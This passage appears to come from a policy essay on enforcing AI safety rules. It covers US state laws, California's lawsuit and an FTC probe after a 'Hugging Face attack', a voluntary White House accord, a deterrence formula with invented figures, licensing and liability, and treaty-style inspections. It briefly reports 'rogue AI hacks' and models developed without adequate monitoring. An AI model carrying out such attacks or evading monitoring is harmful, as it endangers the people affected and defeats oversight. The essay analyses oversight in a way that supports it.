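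| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million revenue | Similar to California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Redacted audit reports, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |

The example company earns enough to count as a large developer, but its training run is too small to fall under SB 53 and probably too small for the other two state laws, which closely follow California's definitions. In Europe, it faces a fine of up to €30 million.

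California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813, approved on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it the first of its kind in the country. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. According to the summary published by CalMatters, the responsible agency can investigate auditors who break the rules, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements. California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring developers to hire them, which could ease the shortage of auditors that a sudden mandate would create.

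### General laws and the White House accord

The first major American lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Seven weeks later he sued, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

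California's suit against OpenAI alleges public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) had reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards.

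General laws can cover conduct that no legislator foresaw. But the state has to persuade a court that the conduct was a nuisance or a deception, which is harder than showing that a required filter was off. These laws also tend to take effect after the harm is done.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it sent them legally binding demands for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands also cover marketing materials, and the agency reportedly plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Marketing matters because consumer law prohibits false claims. If the example company advertised that it screened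 all traffic when it didn't, the FTC could act against it for false advertising even if no law required the filter. The FTC would have a harder time acting against a company that made no such claim.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, set up a team to check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

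These are sensible measures, and an ordinary audit would check for most of them. But the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will develop standards among themselves. Illinois can penalize a developer that skips its audit, while a company that skips one under the accord has broken a promise, which may damage its reputation and could draw FTC scrutiny if it has misled customers.

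Later federal steps have not changed this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, that will coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about early February. The FTC's chairman is a member. OpenAI, a signatory to the accord, acted on it in November by reaching agreements with four evaluators, though it negotiated the terms itself.

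### When a fine deters

A firm that weighs costs against benefits will comply if the fine it expects is larger than the amount it would save by breaking the rule. If P is the chance of a fine, F the size of the fine and S the saving, the fine deters when

P × F > S.

P is the chance that the regulator knows about the developer, inspects it, finds the violation and imposes the fine. It is the product of the four chances in the table, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. All the values are invented.

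| | Example company | Unknown small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows of the developer | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Inspects it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds the violation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Imposes a fine | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a fine | 0.189 | 0.0105 |
| Maximum fine | €30 million | €15 million |
| Expected fine | €5.67 million | €157,500 |

If the example company would save €5 million by leaving out the filter, the maximum European fine is just enough to deter it, because the expected fine is €5.67 million. If the chance of an inspection fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected fine would drop to about €4.5 million and the company would gain by breaking the rule. It would also gain if the regulator usually imposed half the maximum, or if the fine came five years later, since at 5% interest that delay would reduce the expected fine by 22%, to €4.44 million in today's money.

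American state penalties look weak by the same calculation. At these odds, a single $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $189,000. The attorney general would have to prove at least 27 violations in one case for the expected penalty to outweigh a saving of $5 million. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends heavily on whether a court counts each unfiltered request, each day or the whole episode as one violation.

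Making a company give up its profits, as California asks of OpenAI, doesn't deter a calculating firm unless it also faces a penalty. If all the company faced was a 19% chance of losing the €5 million, it would still gain about €4 million on average.

A regulator can also raise the other factors instead of the fine. Inspecting the example company every year would double its expected fine to €11.3 million. Better registration would add little, since the regulator almost certainly knows about the company already. But if better registration raised the unknown developer's chance of being known from 0.05 to 0.9, that developer's expected fine would rise 18-fold, to about €2.8 million. More inspections of known firms would not change it.

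Even then, the small developer may be unable to pay. If it owns €100,000 in total, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only €1,050 at the original odds. It would still gain if it saved €2,000 by skipping refusal tests. Raising the maximum fine from €15 million to €150 million would make no difference to this developer's decision.

The size of the fine also affects whether a company reports its own mistakes. If the example company finds a gap and stays silent, its expected fine is €5.67 million. If reporting the gap brings a guaranteed fine of €10 million, a manager who compares the expected fines will stay silent. The regulator should therefore set the fine for promptly reported gaps well below €5.67 million and keep the maximum for gaps that a company hid.

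This model fits companies that deliberately break the rule better than careless ones, because a manager who doesn't know that the filter is off won't make the calculation. The threat of a fine may still make that manager check more often. The formula also leaves out other things companies care about, such as losing customers after a scandal. Nobody has good estimates of the four probabilities for AI developers, so the formula is better for comparing policies than for predicting what a given company will do.

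### Other forms of pressure

Removing a product from the market can cost a company far more than a fine. The example company earns about €2.7 million a day, so eleven days without sales would cost it as much revenue as the maximum European fine. A suspension also stops the danger while the company repairs the filter, but it hurts customers who did nothing wrong, which makes officials reluctant to use it. An order to close only the unfiltered route would be easier to justify. Neither order would work against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

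A regulator could tell cloud providers to stop renting chips to a developer who ignores its orders. This could stop a developer who depends on rented chips, but it would do little to a company with its own data centre. A mistaken order could also cut off hospitals or schools that use the developer's service, so the law should allow a quick appeal and reserve this measure for serious violations.

Under a licensing system, developers need permission before they train or sell certain models. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for frontier AI in 2023, and the approval scheme in *Certified Safe* works on the same principle. The company has to show that its filter works before it gets permission, so the regulator no longer has to discover that the filter is missing. In the deterrence formula, this means every applicant is inspected. However, reviews delay releases, and a company like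 the one in the example, with 40 releases a year, would always be waiting for approval if each release needed a 30-day review. A licence would therefore have to cover a range of minor changes and require a new review only for those that affect the safeguard. Licensing does not make it easier to find developers who never apply.

Legislators can also make individuals liable. A chief executive who could face prosecution for a false statement about the filter can't treat the penalty as a business expense. American prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees as well as fining the company. Personal liability suits deliberate lies, but it is risky for honest errors. If the engineer on night duty could go to prison for a wrong setting, the company would struggle to fill the job, and the manager who told him to keep the service fast might escape punishment.

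Insurance could turn a distant risk into a yearly bill. If an insurer thought the example company had a 1% chance of causing €100 million in damage this year, it would charge at least €1 million. An audited filter that halved the risk would save the company about €500,000. That saving is an incentive, but it is smaller than the price of a moderate-assurance audit, so insurance alone might not persuade the company to buy one. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate the risk, and no ordinary policy could cover the damage from a successful biological attack. A policy that paid the company's fines would weaken deterrence.

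Governments can make safeguards a condition of their contracts, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. This needs no new regulator, and if a supplier doesn't comply, a ministry can buy from another.

Finally, the law can make developers pay people whom their systems harm. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took reasonable care. Scherer's 2016 proposal uses this difference to encourage developers to have their AI systems certified as safe by an agency. Certification would be voluntary, but developers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence, while those who sold uncertified systems would be strictly liable.

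A company would then compare the cost of certification with what it would save in damages. If the example company expected to pay €4 million a year under strict liability and €1 million under negligence, certification would be worth up to €3 million a year to it. Companies would therefore seek inspection themselves, which is an advantage of the scheme. But if the agency's tests are poor, victims lose the easier claim and gain little safety. The certificate would also have to lapse when the company changed the filter. Otherwise, the company could remove the safeguard and keep its legal protection.

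Liability works best for frequent, traceable harms that a company can afford to pay for. A person injured by a chemical weapon might never learn that the weapon's maker had used the example company's model, and the cost of the damage could exceed the company's assets. A duty to prevent such harms is more useful than a right to sue afterwards.

### Objections and replies

Small firms complain that they have the same fixed costs as large firms but much less revenue. The American states have mostly responded by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. By contrast, the maximum European fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its annual turnover. This is unlikely because the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, but a small provider can't be sure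 of that when it decides whether to publish a model.

A company may also threaten to move abroad, as Scherer feared, but moving would not free it from a law that applies to everyone who sells in a market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three state laws cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major one. To avoid these laws, a company would have to give up its customers in those states. Relocation remains a problem for rules on research and internal use, where a company may have no local customers to lose.

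Critics doubt that officials know enough to judge AI systems, especially when AI companies pay far more than governments. Legislators have responded by turning to outside experts. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Illinois leaves the yearly examination to private auditors. A regulator still needs enough staff of its own to recognise a bad report. Enforcing the filter duty takes less expertise than overseeing general safety, because an official can learn to compare log entries and count misses without knowing how to train a model.

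A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. Large companies have the staff to attend every consultation, and officials may hope for a job with them later. The tenfold cut in New York's penalties doesn't prove capture, since Hochul's stated concern was that the duties were unclear, and the change matched California's law. Publishing audit reports helps guard against capture, because outsiders can ask why a regulator ignored an unfavorable one.

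Another protection is to let several authorities or private citizens enforce the same duty. The states have chosen not to rely on private citizens. Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, while California allows employees to sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. Barring private lawsuits protects companies from many weak claims, but if a state's elected attorney general decides not to act on a missing filter, nobody else can enforce these laws' penalties.

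### Enforcement across borders

A regulator's orders generally have force only in its own territory. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact, but this doesn't guarantee that a fine will be paid. If the example company had its offices, servers and bank accounts outside Europe and refused to pay, the Commission's strongest threat would be to close the European market to it. This would work if the company earned much of its revenue there, but it would have little effect on a developer who gave away weights and sold nothing.

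Evidence can be as hard to obtain as payment of a fine. Logs and staff may be in another country, whose government may see an inspection as an attack on its industry. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase the tension. Cooperation between regulators would help with ordinary cases. The authority where the company is based could test the filter and share the result, so that others don't have to repeat the audit. The authorities would need to trust each other's methods and protect each other's secrets.

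When the suspected violator is a government, or has one protecting it, states need a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-known procedure for surprise visits. Inspectors regularly visit facilities that member states have declared, and any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

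In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the requested area, and the inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. These periods make sense for a chemical plant, which is hard to move and may leave traces that inspectors can sample. They would also suit a search for an undeclared data centre, because thousands of connected chips are hard to remove in a few days. They would be too long for checking a filter, which an engineer can switch on in seconds. An AI treaty would need records that the state had sealed before the challenge, such as daily hashes of logs and settings.

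The convention also protects unrelated secrets through "managed access", which lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. A treaty on AI could not copy this rule, because inspectors at an AI company would need to examine the computers. It would need a different compromise, perhaps a review by a program that both sides trust and that reports only violations.

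No state has ever used a challenge inspection. Supporters can argue that the threat of one deters cheating, but the lack of requests doesn't prove it. Governments have reasons not to request an inspection even when they are suspicious. A request may reveal what their intelligence services know, the accused state may retaliate with its own request, and a search that finds nothing makes the next accusation harder. The same fears would apply to AI, where the evidence is easier to remove and the secrets are commercially more valuable. Making some short-notice visits routine and choosing the sites at random would allow inspections without one government having to accuse another.
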